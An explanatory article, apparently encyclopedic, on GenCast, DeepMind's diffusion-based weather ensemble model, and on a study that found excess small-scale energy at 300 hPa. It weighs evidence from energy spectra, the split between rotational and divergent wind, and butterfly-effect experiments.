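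They also tried random perturbations in GraphCast, which needs them because it has no noise of its own. Perturbations that varied over distances of 30 km gave significantly worse results than ones that varied over 480 km or more. GenCast's noise varies over even shorter distances, but the two are not directly comparable because the denoiser reshapes GenCast's noise before it affects the forecast.

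### The released versions

Google DeepMind has released four trained versions of GenCast:

| Version | Grid | Training data | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast 0p25deg <2019 | 0.25° | ERA5, 1979–2018 | the model described in the paper |
| GenCast 0p25deg Operational <2022 | 0.25° | the same, then the starting states of IFS-HRES, 2016–2021 | forecasts from ECMWF's operational analyses |
| GenCast 1p0deg <2019 | 1° | ERA5, 1979–2018 | computers with less memory |
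| GenCast 1p0deg Mini <2019 | 1°, with a coarser mesh | ERA5, 1979–2018 | cheap demonstrations |

The year in each name is the first year excluded from the training data. DeepMind warns that the Mini version's performance is not representative of the other three. Selz and Craig used a 0.25-degree version with additional training on ECMWF's operational data. Kim and colleagues found the mesoscale flaw in several variants, so a single variant's training data or grid is unlikely to be the cause.

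Google also offered GenCast forecasts as datasets under the name WeatherNext Gen, with a new 50-member forecast every six hours. It retired the datasets on 29 July 2026. The trained models remain available for research, although Google recommends WeatherNext 2 for new projects.

### DeepMind's check of realism

Price and colleagues built a comparison model, GenCast-Perturbed, to find out how much the diffusion method itself contributes. It has nearly the same network but no noise input, and they trained it to minimise the mean squared error of a single 12-hour forecast. Its ensemble members differ only because they start from randomly perturbed states.

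In the Typhoon Hagibis example, GenCast's spectra matched ERA5's at both one and 15 days ahead. The GenCast-Perturbed forecast was already blurry at one day, with too little power at short wavelengths. The blur was no worse at 15 days, probably because the model had learned to average over only 12 hours of uncertainty at a time. The two models share most of their design, so this is better evidence than the Pangu-Weather case that training on squared error causes the blur.

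The preprint gives spectra for ten variables, including temperature at 300 hPa. The only wind above the surface among them is the west-to-east wind at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up. DeepMind's check in the preprint therefore did not cover the wind at 300 hPa, where Kim and colleagues found the flat stretch.

*MAUSAM* (2025), an independent comparison of AI models during the South Asian monsoon, also found that GenCast's spectra were the closest to ERA5's. Its kinetic energy spectrum was almost identical to ERA5's, while nearly all the other models had too little energy over a range of scales. However, more power accumulated near the grid scale at 500 and 850 hPa than at the surface.

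## What the study measured at each scale

Kim and colleagues examined the 300 hPa wind in their 2021 forecasts at lead times from 12 hours to 10 days, which GenCast covers in 20 steps. For each of the three systems, they computed the wind's energy at every wavenumber, in the starting state and at each lead time, to get the shape of the spectrum and how it changed during the forecast. For the two ensembles, they also computed how much the members differed at each wavenumber.

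A full year of forecasts matters most for the largest scales. Each wavenumber *n* has 2*n* + 1 spherical harmonics, so an average at *n* = 100 (about 400 km) uses 201 of them, while all motions of 10,000 km and more (*n* = 1 to 4) have only 24. One forecast is enough for a fairly steady estimate at 400 km, but not for planetary waves, which can stay unusually strong or weak for weeks. The studies by Selz and Craig and by Chen and colleagues based their main comparisons on a single starting date, 26 June 2021, chosen for the strong thunderstorms over North America. The GIST study therefore has broader evidence on planetary scales.

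### Kinetic energy by wavenumber

Per kilogram of air, the kinetic energy at a grid point is

KE = ½ (*u*² + *v*²)

where *u* is the west-to-east wind and *v* the south-to-north wind. With both in metres per second, KE comes out in m²/s². A jet-stream wind of 40 m/s has a KE of 800 m²/s², and a breeze of 4 m/s has 8.

A map of KE doesn't show whether the energy belongs to a broad current or to many small eddies. To find out, researchers split the wind field into spherical harmonics and add up the energy at each wavenumber. They avoid using *u* and *v* directly, because "east" and "north" point in different directions at different places on a sphere and have no meaning at the poles. Instead, they use the vorticity ζ, which measures how fast the air spins locally, and the divergence δ, which measures how fast it spreads apart. The standard formula, which Chen and colleagues write out in full,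 is equivalent to

KE(*n*) = *a*² / (4*n*(*n* + 1)) × Σ (|ζₙᵐ|² + |δₙᵐ|²), summed over *m* from −*n* to *n*

Here *a* is the Earth's radius, and *m* numbers the 2*n* + 1 harmonics with wavenumber *n*. Vorticity and divergence depend on how quickly the wind changes from place to place, which exaggerates small features. Dividing by *n*(*n* + 1) corrects for this. Adding up KE(*n*) over all wavenumbers gives the global average kinetic energy. The formula has separate terms for vorticity and divergence, so it can also give a spectrum for each.

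### Difference kinetic energy and its ceiling

As a formula, difference kinetic energy is

DKE = var(*u*) + var(*v*)

Suppose that an ensemble has three members, with these winds at one grid point in the jet stream:

| Member | *u* (m/s) | *v* (m/s) | KE (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | 462.5 |
| B | 34 | −1 | 578.5 |
| C | 41 | 2 | 842.5 |
| Mean | 35 | 2 | 627.8 |

The variance is the sum of the squared departures from the mean, divided by one less than the number of members:

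var(*u*) = ((−5)² + (−1)² + 6²) / 2 = 31

var(*v*) = (3² + (−3)² + 0²) / 2 = 9

DKE = 31 + 9 = 40 m²/s²

The members all have a strong westerly wind, but its speed differs between them by several metres per second. To get DKE by wavenumber, researchers split the differences between members into harmonics in the same way.

DKE cannot grow for ever. Once the members have nothing in common at some wavenumber, crests in some of them cancel troughs in others, so the ensemble mean there is close to zero. The variance is then just the average square of the wind (angle brackets mark an average over members):

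DKE = ⟨*u*²⟩ + ⟨*v*²⟩ = 2 × ½ (⟨*u*²⟩ + ⟨*v*²⟩) = 2 KE

Difference kinetic energy (DKE) is saturated when it reaches twice the background spectrum. Selz and Craig use this level to test whether uncertainty has a physical origin. If it does, it should level off there, and uncertainty that levels off far below is suspect.

The factor of two applies only to motions without a permanent part. The jet stream blows from the west in every member, however long the forecast, so some of the energy at planetary scales never adds to the differences between members, and the ceiling there is lower. In the example, DKE is about 3% of twice the mean KE. It could grow a great deal but would never reach 100% at that grid point. Small eddies have few permanent features, so twice the mean KE is a good approximation of the ceiling at the mesoscale.

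How long DKE grows depends on how far below its ceiling it starts. Selz and Craig give a doubling time of about a day for uncertainty of the size found in operational forecasts. At that rate, DKE that starts at 1% of its ceiling takes nearly a week to reach it, while DKE that starts at 50% takes about a day.

### More energy at the smallest scales

As the forecast goes on, the smallest scales gain energy in GenCast but lose it in IFS-HRES and IFS-ENS. GenCast's spectrum also has the wrong shape. Kim and colleagues found that one 12-hour step from a realistic weather state flattens it at high wavenumbers, and the energy there rises slowly further over the following days.

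*Good Forecast, Missing Physics* attributes the loss in the physics-based models to dissipation, the process by which friction turns small-scale motion into heat, and interprets GenCast's gain as a sign that it lacks this physics. However, dissipation alone does not determine which way the curve should move. The real atmosphere constantly dissipates energy, but larger currents and storms replace it. Averaged over a year of starting dates, the atmosphere has as much small-scale energy ten days after the start as at the start. A perfect model with a perfect starting state would therefore show no drift.

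The downward drift in ECMWF's forecasts probably has more than one cause. Chen and colleagues point out that observation errors add noise to an ensemble's starting states. These errors are largely unrelated from one point to the next, so they add energy at short wavelengths. A physics-based model should lose this energy as it smooths the noise away, but it loses too much if it also smooths away real eddies. The shape of GenCast's spectrum is therefore stronger evidence of a flaw than the direction of the drift, because the real spectrum continues to fall below 400 km.

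The starting state can also cause a drift when the model is not at fault. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), a framework for testing the physical consistency of AI weather models, first compared IFS-HRES forecasts with ERA5, and the forecasts appeared to create energy at fine scales. The effect disappeared when the same forecasts were compared with ECMWF's operational analysis, which has more fine-scale energy than ERA5.

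GenCast could show a similar false drift. If a version trained on the operational analysis started from ERA5, its energy would rise towards the level in its training data. But its spectrum would still slope downwards, like that of the analysis, and would not become flat. The GIST team also found the flat mesoscale in four versions of GenCast. If these are the four that DeepMind has released, only one was trained on the operational analysis, and two run on a one-degree grid. That grid cannot hold waves shorter than about 220 km, so the spectra of those two versions would have to flatten somewhere between 400 and 220 km. The flattening could not then come only from the last few wavelengths that the 0.25-degree grid can hold.

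GenCast can gain energy relative to the starting state without having too much energy throughout the mesoscale. Selz and Craig also measured at 300 hPa and found that GenCast retains its energy down to scales of about 300 km. Their measurement covers the third day of the forecast and compares GenCast with the unperturbed member of ECMWF's ensemble. The two results are compatible if GenCast's spectrum has a flat stretch at low energy, because a low, flat line can lie below a sloping one over much of the mesoscale and cross it only near the shortest wavelengths.

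### How the spread grows

At synoptic scales, GenCast's ensemble members drift apart at a realistic rate, which is the main success in the GIST results. Synoptic systems bring most of the day-to-day changes in weather outside the tropics. DeepMind trained GenCast only on single steps, but the members still drift apart at a realistic rate when the model chains steps together.

At planetary scales, Kim and colleagues found weaker growth in GenCast than in IFS-ENS. An ensemble with growth that is too weak at these scales underestimates the uncertainty in the largest waves, which steer weather systems over a week or more. This may be because GenCast's members can start from identical states, whereas ECMWF's members differ from the start, including in their large-scale flow. Price and colleagues found that GenCast's spread was slightly too small without perturbed starting states. Their result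 fits this explanation but does not prove it, because their experiment did not separate planetary waves from smaller ones.

Price and colleagues also compared the overall spread of GenCast's ensemble with the error of its average forecast. The two should be about equal in a reliable ensemble, and in GenCast with perturbed starting states they nearly were from the second or third day on. This comparison pools all wavenumbers, so spread and error can match even if the spread is too small at planetary scales. Chen and colleagues examined planetary waves separately and found growth similar to that of IFS-ENS at 500 hPa, but only over five days and from one starting date. The weakness could depend on height, season, lead time or GenCast version.

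The GIST team found no realistic growth of DKE in GenCast at the mesoscale. Chen and colleagues summarise the study as suggesting that GenCast underestimates DKE growth at both very large and very small scales. The small-scale result is hard to interpret because the mesoscale spread of IFS-ENS is saturated from the start and does not grow either.

Random noise makes the problem worse. Suppose that each member contains its own noise, unrelated to that of the others, and that this noise adds an amount *ε* to the KE at some wavenumber. It then adds 2*ε* to the DKE:

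DKE = 2 KE + 2*ε* = 2 (KE + *ε*)

The noise raises the ensemble's spread and its ceiling by the same amount, so the ensemble stays exactly at its ceiling. Meaningless noise therefore has the same ratio of DKE to KE as real eddies that have become unpredictable. If the noise accumulates during the forecast, DKE also increases, even though no error has physically grown. Because a DKE curve alone cannot distinguish these cases, the evidence against GenCast at the mesoscale comes mainly from the KE spectrum and tests of the wind's structure.

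### Why DeepMind found a match with ERA5

Price and colleagues found a close match with ERA5 at 1 and 15 days, whereas the GIST study found a flat stretch that is present at 12 hours and persists. Lead time therefore cannot explain the difference. The remaining possible explanations are the plotting method, the range of wavenumbers, the variable, the height and the data used for comparison.

Spectra are normally plotted on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The table gives a simple example of how much such a plot can hide. It assumes a real spectrum with a slope of −3, the slope Chen and colleagues found in both GenCast and IFS-ENS at 500 hPa, and adds a constant amount of noise equal to 1% of the energy at *n* = 100. The last column is for a plot 10 cm high that covers six powers of ten.

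| Wavenumber *n* (wavelength) | Real energy | With noise | Excess | Shift of the line on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (400 km) | 100 | 101 | 1% | less than 0.1 mm |
| 200 (200 km) | 12.5 | 13.5 | 8% | 0.6 mm |
| 400 (100 km) | 1.56 | 2.56 | 64% | 3.6 mm |
| 720 (56 km) | 0.27 | 1.27 | 373% | 11 mm |

The noise is too small to notice on such a plot at scales of 200 km and larger. At 100 km it is about as wide as a thick pen stroke, and at the smallest scales it is obvious. Researchers using a one-degree grid would miss almost all of it unless they plotted the change from the starting state.

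A spectrum that was completely level at wavelengths below 400 km would be obvious even on a logarithmic plot. At *n* = 720, it would have 373 times as much energy as a spectrum with a slope of −3, and its line would be more than 4 cm higher. If the 300 hPa wind spectrum is this flat, the variables that DeepMind plotted must behave differently. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the flattening begins at much shorter wavelengths, because the spectra could then match over most of the range and separate only at the shortest wavelengths.

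*GraphCast* (2022), DeepMind's paper on its earlier model, showed each spectrum on logarithmic axes and also as a ratio to ERA5. A ratio plot is more sensitive and would make the 8% excess at 200 km easy to see. The paper also notes that short wavelengths contribute little to the total power. For wind, the slopes measured in the atmosphere imply that waves shorter than 400 km have only about 2% of the energy of all waves shorter than 4,000 km, so even doubling the mesoscale energy would barely change the total.

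The humidity spectrum in DeepMind's main example is a lenient test for small-scale noise. Humidity varies sharply over short distances, for instance at the edge of a cloud, so its real spectrum has plenty of power at small scales and a little noise can go unnoticed. Geopotential, which describes the height of a pressure surface, is much smoother. In large-scale balanced flow, the wind depends on the slope of this surface, and the geopotential spectrum falls more steeply than the wind spectrum by two powers of *n*. The same relative amount of noise would therefore show up first in geopotential, then in wind and last in humidity.

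*U-Cast* (2026), which introduced another AI ensemble model, reports that after 10 days the model's spectra in the middle latitudes are realistic for humidity and the surface variables, but tend to have too much small-scale power in geopotential, temperature and wind. One model can therefore pass the test for humidity and fail it for wind. These results cannot show what GenCast does, because U-Cast runs on a much coarser grid and works differently.

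The difference in variable is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. DeepMind's additional spectra include geopotential at 500 hPa, where noise should be easier to see than in the wind. If noise were obvious in the wind at 300 hPa but absent from this geopotential spectrum, it would have to affect the two variables, or the two heights, unequally.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is smaller near the ground. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which compares ensemble models on tropical cyclones, includes spectra of global sea-level pressure and 10 m wind for 2021 to 2023. In these spectra, GenCast had slightly less small-scale energy than ERA5, not more, even though the period includes the year of the GIST study. *MAUSAM* also shows a greater build-up of power above the surface. If the build-up keeps increasing with height, the jet-stream level would be among the worst places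 for GenCast, but the ensemble comparison did not extend to 300 hPa. DeepMind did plot the temperature spectrum at 300 hPa, which should also flatten if height were the only cause.

**Reference data.** DeepMind compared GenCast with ERA5, while the GIST team's main comparison was with ECMWF's forecasts. These references differ at exactly the scales in question. ERA5's model represents waves up to *n* = 639, or about 63 km, and the IFS-HRES model goes up to *n* = 1,279. *GraphCast* lists several possible causes for the differences between their spectra, including model versions and settings, resolution, data assimilation and interpolation to a common grid. Interpolation matters here because a 0.25-degree grid can hold waves up to *n* = 720, so energy from 640 to 720 has no real counterpart in ERA5.

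The reference data must also match the version of GenCast being tested. According to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), the paper on a later Google DeepMind model, the forecasts that Google distributed as WeatherNext Gen came from a GenCast fine-tuned on the starting states of IFS-HRES. In the cyclone comparison, these starting states had much more small-scale energy than ERA5 in 2025, and the operational GenCast stayed close to them, with slightly less energy in the wind. Compared with ERA5, that version would show excess small-scale energy even if it had reproduced its training data perfectly. The choice of reference therefore affects how much energy GenCast should have, but a flat spectrum is unrealistic either way, since neither ERA5 nor the operational analysis has one.

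The most likely explanation is a combination of variable and height, with a flat stretch that becomes prominent only at wavelengths well below 400 km. The published comparisons don't settle this, because DeepMind's spectra leave out the wind at 300 hPa, *MAUSAM* stops at 500 hPa, and Selz and Craig used ECMWF's model rather than ERA5 as their reference at 300 hPa. A direct test would start the ERA5-trained version of GenCast from ERA5 and plot the ratio of the two wind spectra at 300 hPa, from *n* = 100 to *n* = 639. A ratio near one throughout would contradict the GIST finding. A steep rise would show the wavelength at which the spectra stop matching.

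## Evidence that the small-scale energy is leftover noise

A flat spectrum shows that GenCast has the wrong amount of energy at small scales, but not whether that energy is weather or noise. To find out, Kim and colleagues separated the wind's swirling motion from its spreading motion, mapped where the wind changes sharply, and compared small eddies with the larger flow around them. The results all fit noise, but the balance they found between swirling and spreading motion also occurs in real weather.

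### Rotational and divergent wind

The Helmholtz decomposition splits any horizontal wind into a rotational and a divergent part. In a wave where the wind varies only from west to east, a wind that blows alternately north and south is rotational, because neighbouring strips of air slide past each other and the air between them spins without piling up anywhere. A wind that blows alternately east and west is divergent, because the air piles up in some places and spreads out in others without spinning. For a wave in any direction, the wind across that direction is rotational and the wind along it is divergent.

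Highs and lows are almost entirely rotational, because the Earth's rotation deflects the air until it flows along lines of equal pressure. Random noise follows no such rule. Take a wave that points at an angle θ to the east, and let *u* and *v* be independent random numbers, each with variance *s*²:

divergent part = *u* cos θ + *v* sin θ, with variance *s*² cos² θ + *s*² sin² θ = *s*²

rotational part = *v* cos θ − *u* sin θ, with variance *s*² cos² θ + *s*² sin² θ = *s*²

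The two parts have equal energy. GenCast scales its noise separately for each variable, so the noise in *u* may be somewhat stronger than in *v*. The split then varies with direction but is still equal on average, because cos² θ and sin² θ both average ½. Smooth random fields also split equally, just as white noise does, as long as *u* and *v* are unrelated.

In GenCast's mesoscale, the two parts have the same magnitude. Hisu Kim recalls in *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* that the team then began to wonder whether it was looking at the diffusion noise itself. According to the same account, the two parts stay "strictly separated at certain scales" in the real atmosphere. That is true at synoptic scales, but aircraft have measured something quite different in the mesoscale.

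Callies, Ferrari and Bühler (2014), in *Transition from geostrophic turbulence to inertia–gravity waves in the atmospheric energy spectrum*, analysed winds from 458 long stretches of airliner flights over the northern middle latitudes. The rotational part dominated at synoptic scales. The divergent part became comparable at about 500 km and was slightly larger at shorter wavelengths. An earlier analysis by Lindborg had found the rotational part slightly larger. Lindborg (2024), in *Helmholtz decompositions of horizontal structure functions*, notes that both analyses put the two parts at the same order of magnitude and that the dispute is about the cause. Callies and colleagues attribute the mesoscale winds to inertia–gravity waves, which are gravity waves large and slow enough for the Earth's rotation to affect them. Lindborg argues that the motions are neither such waves nor balanced flow.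 Whichever explanation is right, measured mesoscale winds are split roughly equally between the two parts, so such a split does not prove that the energy is noise.

The ratio at 300 hPa is less certain. Most of the 458 flight segments were in the lower stratosphere, whereas 300 hPa lies in the upper troposphere over much of the globe. *The Dynamics of Mesoscale Winds in the Upper Troposphere and Lower Stratosphere* (Callies, Bühler and Ferrari, 2016) separated the two layers and added data from a research aircraft. In the upper troposphere, the airliner data had relatively more rotational energy, but in the research aircraft data, divergent energy clearly dominated. The authors had high confidence in the research aircraft data but called for more datasets.

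Comparisons with physics-based models don't settle whether GenCast's small-scale energy is leftover noise. *Mass Transport in a Moist Planetary Climate Model* (2021) found the rotational and divergent parts comparable near the smallest scales its model resolves, even though no noise was injected into that model. *A new formulation of the atmospheric spectral energy budget* (2012) compared two high-resolution global models, and in one the divergent part was so weak that it barely affected the mesoscale spectrum. GenCast's forecasts could therefore differ from ECMWF's partly because ECMWF's have too little divergent wind.

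Repeating the split between rotational and divergent energy by latitude and height would separate noise from waves better than the global split does. Noise would divide equally between the two parts everywhere. *Near-surface ocean kinetic energy spectra and small scale intermittency* (2020) cites aircraft analyses in which the ratio varies with both latitude and height, and according to *Quantifying gravity wave forcing using scale invariance*, divergent energy increasingly dominates at higher altitudes in high-resolution models.

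The other check uses temperature. In inertia–gravity waves, wind and temperature vary together, so the total energy (kinetic plus potential) is twice the divergent kinetic energy. In 2014, Callies and colleagues predicted the total energy from the winds alone, and their prediction closely matched the measured total in the mesoscale. GenCast draws its temperature noise independently of its wind noise, so leftover noise would pass this test only by chance.

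### How much noise it would take

The earlier example of noise on a steep spectrum used a constant noise level. White noise looks flat only in a spectrum that averages over the 2*n* + 1 harmonics at each wavenumber *n*. If the spectrum adds them up instead, the energy of the noise rises almost in proportion to *n*.

The following example is an illustration, not a measurement of GenCast. It keeps the slope of −3 and the 1% of noise at *n* = 100 but lets the noise rise with *n*, and the real wind is 80% rotational and 20% divergent at every scale. The noise takes over where the two energies are equal:

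100 × (*n*/100)⁻³ = 1 × (*n*/100), so *n* = 100 × 100^(1/4) ≈ 316, or about 126 km

| Wavenumber *n* (wavelength) | Real energy | Noise | Total | Divergent share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (400 km) | 100 | 1 | 101 | 20% |
| 200 (200 km) | 12.5 | 2 | 14.5 | 24% |
| 316 (126 km) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 35% |
| 400 (100 km) | 1.6 | 4 | 5.6 | 42% |
| 600 (67 km) | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 48% |
| 720 (56 km) | 0.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 49% |

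Between *n* = 300 and *n* = 600, the real energy falls by a factor of eight, but the total, including noise, varies by only about 20%, which would look like a plateau on a logarithmic plot. The rotational and divergent parts converge over the same range, so a single cause can produce both the flat tail and the equal split. If the real spectrum fell as *n* to the power −5/3, as in aircraft measurements, the same noise would dominate only from *n* ≈ 560, or about 71 km.

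The example can be converted into wind speeds. The aircraft value that Durran and Gingrich used corresponds to a kinetic energy of about 0.03 m²/s² at *n* = 100. Noise with 1% of that energy, spread over all wavenumbers up to 720, changes each wind component at each grid point by about 0.9 m/s (one standard deviation). For noise of σ metres per second, the takeover comes at roughly

*n* ≈ 300 / √σ

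GenCast's last denoising pass starts with noise at 0.03 times a typical 12-hour change. If the wind at 300 hPa typically changes by 10 m/s in 12 hours, that noise is 0.3 m/s. Even if the model removed none of it, the noise would dominate the energy spectrum only at wavelengths below about 73 km (*n* ≈ 550). To dominate from 400 km, it would have to be about 9 m/s, nearly as large as the 12-hour change, and GenCast could not score as well as it does with that much noise. White noise left over from the last pass therefore cannot explain a plateau that starts at 400 km. Either the flattening becomes strong only at much shorter wavelengths, or the network has turned some of the noise into larger features.

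### Grain in the jet stream

Kim and colleagues also mapped the KE gradient, the rate at which kinetic energy changes from place to place. The gradient is large at the edges of a jet stream. If the wind drops from 60 to 20 m/s over 300 km, KE falls from 1,800 to 200 m²/s², a gradient of about 5 m²/s² per kilometre. In ERA5, IFS-HRES and IFS-ENS, these edges appear as long, thin filaments along the middle-latitude jets. GenCast's map is grainy instead, and *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* compares it to the static on an old television screen. The abstract calls the pattern isotropic, meaning it has no preferred direction.

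Blurring, the usual fault of AI models, would make the filaments wider and fainter, whereas grain requires extra variation between neighbouring points. Real gravity waves also vary over short distances, but they tend to come in bursts. In 2014 Callies and colleagues described the atmospheric wave field as probably very uneven in space and time, whereas noise covers the whole map. The map is therefore better evidence for noise than the equal split is. Fine resolution alone does not create the grain, because IFS-HRES had a much finer grid than GenCast and still produced clean filaments.

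The map also exaggerates the noise. Taking a gradient multiplies the energy at each wavenumber by about *n*², which amplifies the smallest waves most. In the example above, the noise has about half as much energy as the real wind between 400 and 56 km, but contributes more than three times as much to the variance of the wind gradient. Kinetic energy (KE) also depends on the square of the wind speed, so the same random error changes it more in a fast wind. An error of 0.9 m/s changes KE by about 45 m²/s² where the wind is 50 m/s, but by only 9 m²/s² where it is 10 m/s. Between neighbouring points 28 km apart in the jet, such errors would produce gradients of about 2 m²/s² per kilometre, nearly half the real gradient at the jet's edge.

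The abstract concludes that GenCast fails to reproduce the filaments, but noise might be hiding them. Removing all waves shorter than about 100 km from each system's wind and redrawing the maps would test this. If GenCast's filaments then looked like those in ERA5, its jet would be accurate, with noise added on top. If they were still broad or broken, the model would also have the larger structure wrong.

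### Weak links to the larger flow

In the real atmosphere, small-scale winds depend on the large-scale flow and the terrain. For example, strong wind crossing a mountain range creates lee waves downwind of the peaks. The 2014 study by Callies and colleagues cites aircraft measurements in which mesoscale energy was up to six times as large over mountains as over flat terrain. High-resolution physics-based models show a similar pattern. Injected noise doesn't depend on wind or terrain, so mesoscale energy that comes from noise should vary little with either.

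Kim and colleagues found only weak interactions between large-scale and mesoscale winds in GenCast, and they suggest that the model misrepresents how air flows over topography. Noise could also explain the finding without a separate fault in how GenCast handles mountains, because it would weaken the measured link even if the model's mountain waves were correct. For example, the model might reproduce the sixfold contrast in mesoscale energy between mountains and flat ground exactly, then add noise everywhere with as much energy as the real mesoscale wind over flat ground. The contrast would then fall to (6 + 1) to (1 + 1), or 3.5 to 1.

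GenCast could also represent mountain waves poorly even without noise, because lee waves can form and disappear within one of its 12-hour steps and ERA5 lacks some of the fine detail needed to learn them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare the difference in energy between mountains and plains instead of the ratio. Adding uniform noise changes the ratio but leaves the difference at five units in the example.

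### The same tail in other models

Kim and colleagues found the flat mesoscale in the four versions of GenCast and in AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble model. Chen and colleagues independently support part of this finding. At 500 hPa, they found that total energy at wavenumbers above 70 increased during the forecast in both GenCast and AIFS-ENS but decreased in IFS-ENS.

The tail recurs across GenCast versions, but this does not show that it comes from the noise, because all the versions DeepMind has released share the same basic design and any shared component could cause it. AIFS-ENS is more informative because its developers trained it differently and it has no denoising passes, so the diffusion process cannot be the common cause. Like GenCast, it takes in spatially uncorrelated noise, which favours the abstract's broader explanation that the problem affects noise-conditioned models generally.

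But the two models have other things in common. Both learned from ECMWF analyses, and both use a network that processes the weather on an internal grid and then converts the result back to the output grid. A network that reconstructs fine detail badly could add small-scale errors in both models even without the injected noise.

### From resemblance to cause

"Leftover noise" could mean two different faults. The first is that the denoiser fails to clear all the noise, and some of it remains on top of the forecast wind. The second is that the model fails to shape the noise into realistic eddies. Even a perfect diffusion model makes its small eddies out of noise, so the random input always influences where they appear. But a network that has learned how much small-scale energy the wind should have, and not how real eddies are arranged, could simply scale the noise to that amount without giving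 it a realistic structure.

Either fault would produce an equal split, grain on the map, and weak links to the larger flow. The flat tail favours incomplete removal, since noise merely scaled to match ERA5 would have a spectrum that keeps falling. The gradual rise in energy after the first step also fits incomplete removal, because noise that survives one step enters the next. But incomplete removal cannot occur in AIFS-ENS, where the network has to turn the noise into wind before the noise can affect the forecast. The similar tails in the two models may therefore have somewhat different causes.

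Chen and colleagues also suggest that energy may build up in GenCast and AIFS-ENS because both models use spatially uncorrelated noise. But NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a physics-based core with a neural network, uses spatially correlated noise, and its rotational and divergent parts also merge beyond about *n* = 100. Its spread between members is nearly flat there at the first time step, which Chen and colleagues interpret as white noise. The merging starts close to the limit of the model's coarse grid, which is about *n* = 130, so it may depend more on resolution than on the kind of noise.

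Numerical rounding is another possible source of randomness. Selz and Craig found that graphics processors introduce small errors into several AI models, partly because the models use lower precision on them. The hardware hardly affected the energy spectrum of the models they could also run on ordinary processors. They could run GenCast only on graphics processors, but rounding is unlikely to explain a tail visible in the energy of a single forecast. In their main GenCast experiment, they gave every member the same random numbers. This removes the differences that noise causes between members, but each forecast still contains the noise, so the experiment cannot show whether the noise causes the tail.

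Neither the abstract nor *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* mentions an experiment that changes only the noise. DeepMind's noise-free comparison model, GenCast-Perturbed, also has a different training objective, so comparing it with GenCast doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

Researchers could test directly whether the small-scale energy is leftover noise by running the released GenCast from the same starting states with the same random numbers and changing only the noise settings. They could remove the 5% boost to the fresh noise, or lower the noise level at the start of the last pass from 0.03 to 0.02, the lowest level in GenCast's training. The second change would reduce the variance of the noise at that point by 56%. If noise from the last pass causes the excess small-scale energy, that excess should fall by about the same proportion after a single 12-hour step. If it stayed the same,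 the network would probably be generating the energy itself.

For AIFS-ENS, the equivalent would be to vary the strength of the noise input. To find out whether the noise's lack of spatial correlation matters, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with white noise and one with smoother noise.

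## Whether the study tests the butterfly effect

The paper by Kim and colleagues mentions the butterfly effect in its title but not in its abstract. Selz and Craig object that the study tests something else, because GenCast's random numbers separate its ensemble members by far more than the tiny errors in the butterfly effect's strict definition. Chen and colleagues found that after one step the members are about as far apart as those of IFS-ENS, whose differences reflect the errors in today's forecasts. Selz and Craig use wind differences a thousandth of the usual size, or a millionth of the usual difference kinetic energy (DKE).

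The reference forecasts, from IFS-ENS, also start with errors as large as those in today's forecasts, so they largely skip the stage of fast error growth in clouds. Even a perfect AI model would not have shown the strict butterfly effect in this comparison. The GIST study can therefore reveal faults in GenCast's ordinary error growth and small-scale energy, but not whether GenCast has the strict effect.

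### The case for the broader meaning

Scientists do not agree on one definition of the butterfly effect. *Three Kinds of Butterfly Effects within Lorenz Models* (2022) distinguishes three meanings: sensitive dependence on the starting state, the ability of a tiny disturbance to create an organised circulation far away, and the "hypothetical role" of small-scale processes in limiting predictability. It treats the first as the well-accepted definition. Selz and Craig's strict sense of the term is the third.

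The strict effect is also harder to establish. In *Butterfly effects*, a reply to Palmer's article on the subject, Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) argue that a butterfly cannot cause a distant tornado because molecular friction dominates at tiny scales. They treat that question as separate from sensitive dependence. Palmer answered that their model is only heuristic and pointed to work suggesting that even the motions of individual molecules could affect large circulations within a finite time. A study of practical forecasts can reasonably prefer the meaning that does not depend on this dispute.

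Chen and colleagues also use the broader meaning, defining the butterfly effect as the growth of small initial differences into substantial ones. They look for a peak in the DKE spectrum that moves to larger scales as the small scales saturate, and all the AI ensembles they tested, including GenCast, show this. They also conclude that AI models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales, but their evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM-ENS. At 400 km, its DKE started more than ten times below that of IFS-ENS and did not rise. GenCast's DKE at that scale was already near saturation after the first step, so it had almost no room to grow.

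The GIST team's own description of the butterfly effect fits the study less well. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* describes the effect as tiny errors that rapidly amplify into major shifts in the weather, and the team's forecasts did not isolate errors of that kind. But the flat tail and weak planetary growth that the team measured would be faults in an ensemble under either definition.

### A test with almost identical starting states

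Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, a pilot study, found that tiny errors grow much too slowly in Pangu-Weather. They suspected either that the model was too smooth or that something was missing from its training data. For the 2026 study they added five models that differ widely in design:

- Aurora, a large transformer pretrained on a mixture of forecasts, analyses and climate simulations
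- FourCastNet, which processes the weather as waves
- GraphCast, DeepMind's earlier model
- NeuralGCM, a hybrid with a physics-based core, here without random input
- GenCast, the only one of the six that generates forecasts from noise

NeuralGCM has about 31 million adjustable parameters and Aurora 1.3 billion, so the comparison also covers a wide range of sizes.

Every main experiment had five members and started at 00 UTC on 26 June 2021. Selz and Craig took the differences between members from ECMWF's repeated data assimilations and shrank them to 0.1% of their original size. If the wind in an analysis is typically uncertain by 2 m/s, the members then differ by 2 mm/s. Selz and Craig left out the singular vectors that ECMWF adds to its own ensemble and ran the models for three days.

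Selz and Craig gave all five members the same seed, the starting value from which a computer generates random numbers, so that GenCast's randomness would not overwhelm these differences. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so the tiny differences in the starting state were the only intended cause of spread. In the earlier one-number example, where the noise decides between a change of +1 and one of −1, every member would start from the same noise and almost always reach the same outcome. A tiny change in the weather could alter one member's outcome only if the noise lay almost exactly on the border between +1 and −1.

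The reference has to be a model, since nobody can observe two almost identical atmospheres. The main reference was the physics-based model ICON on a 2.5 km grid, which is fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly. The researchers also ran ICON at 20, 40 and 80 km, where a simplified scheme represents the storms. The 20 km grid is close to that of most of the AI models, and the 80 km version is about as smooth as most of them.

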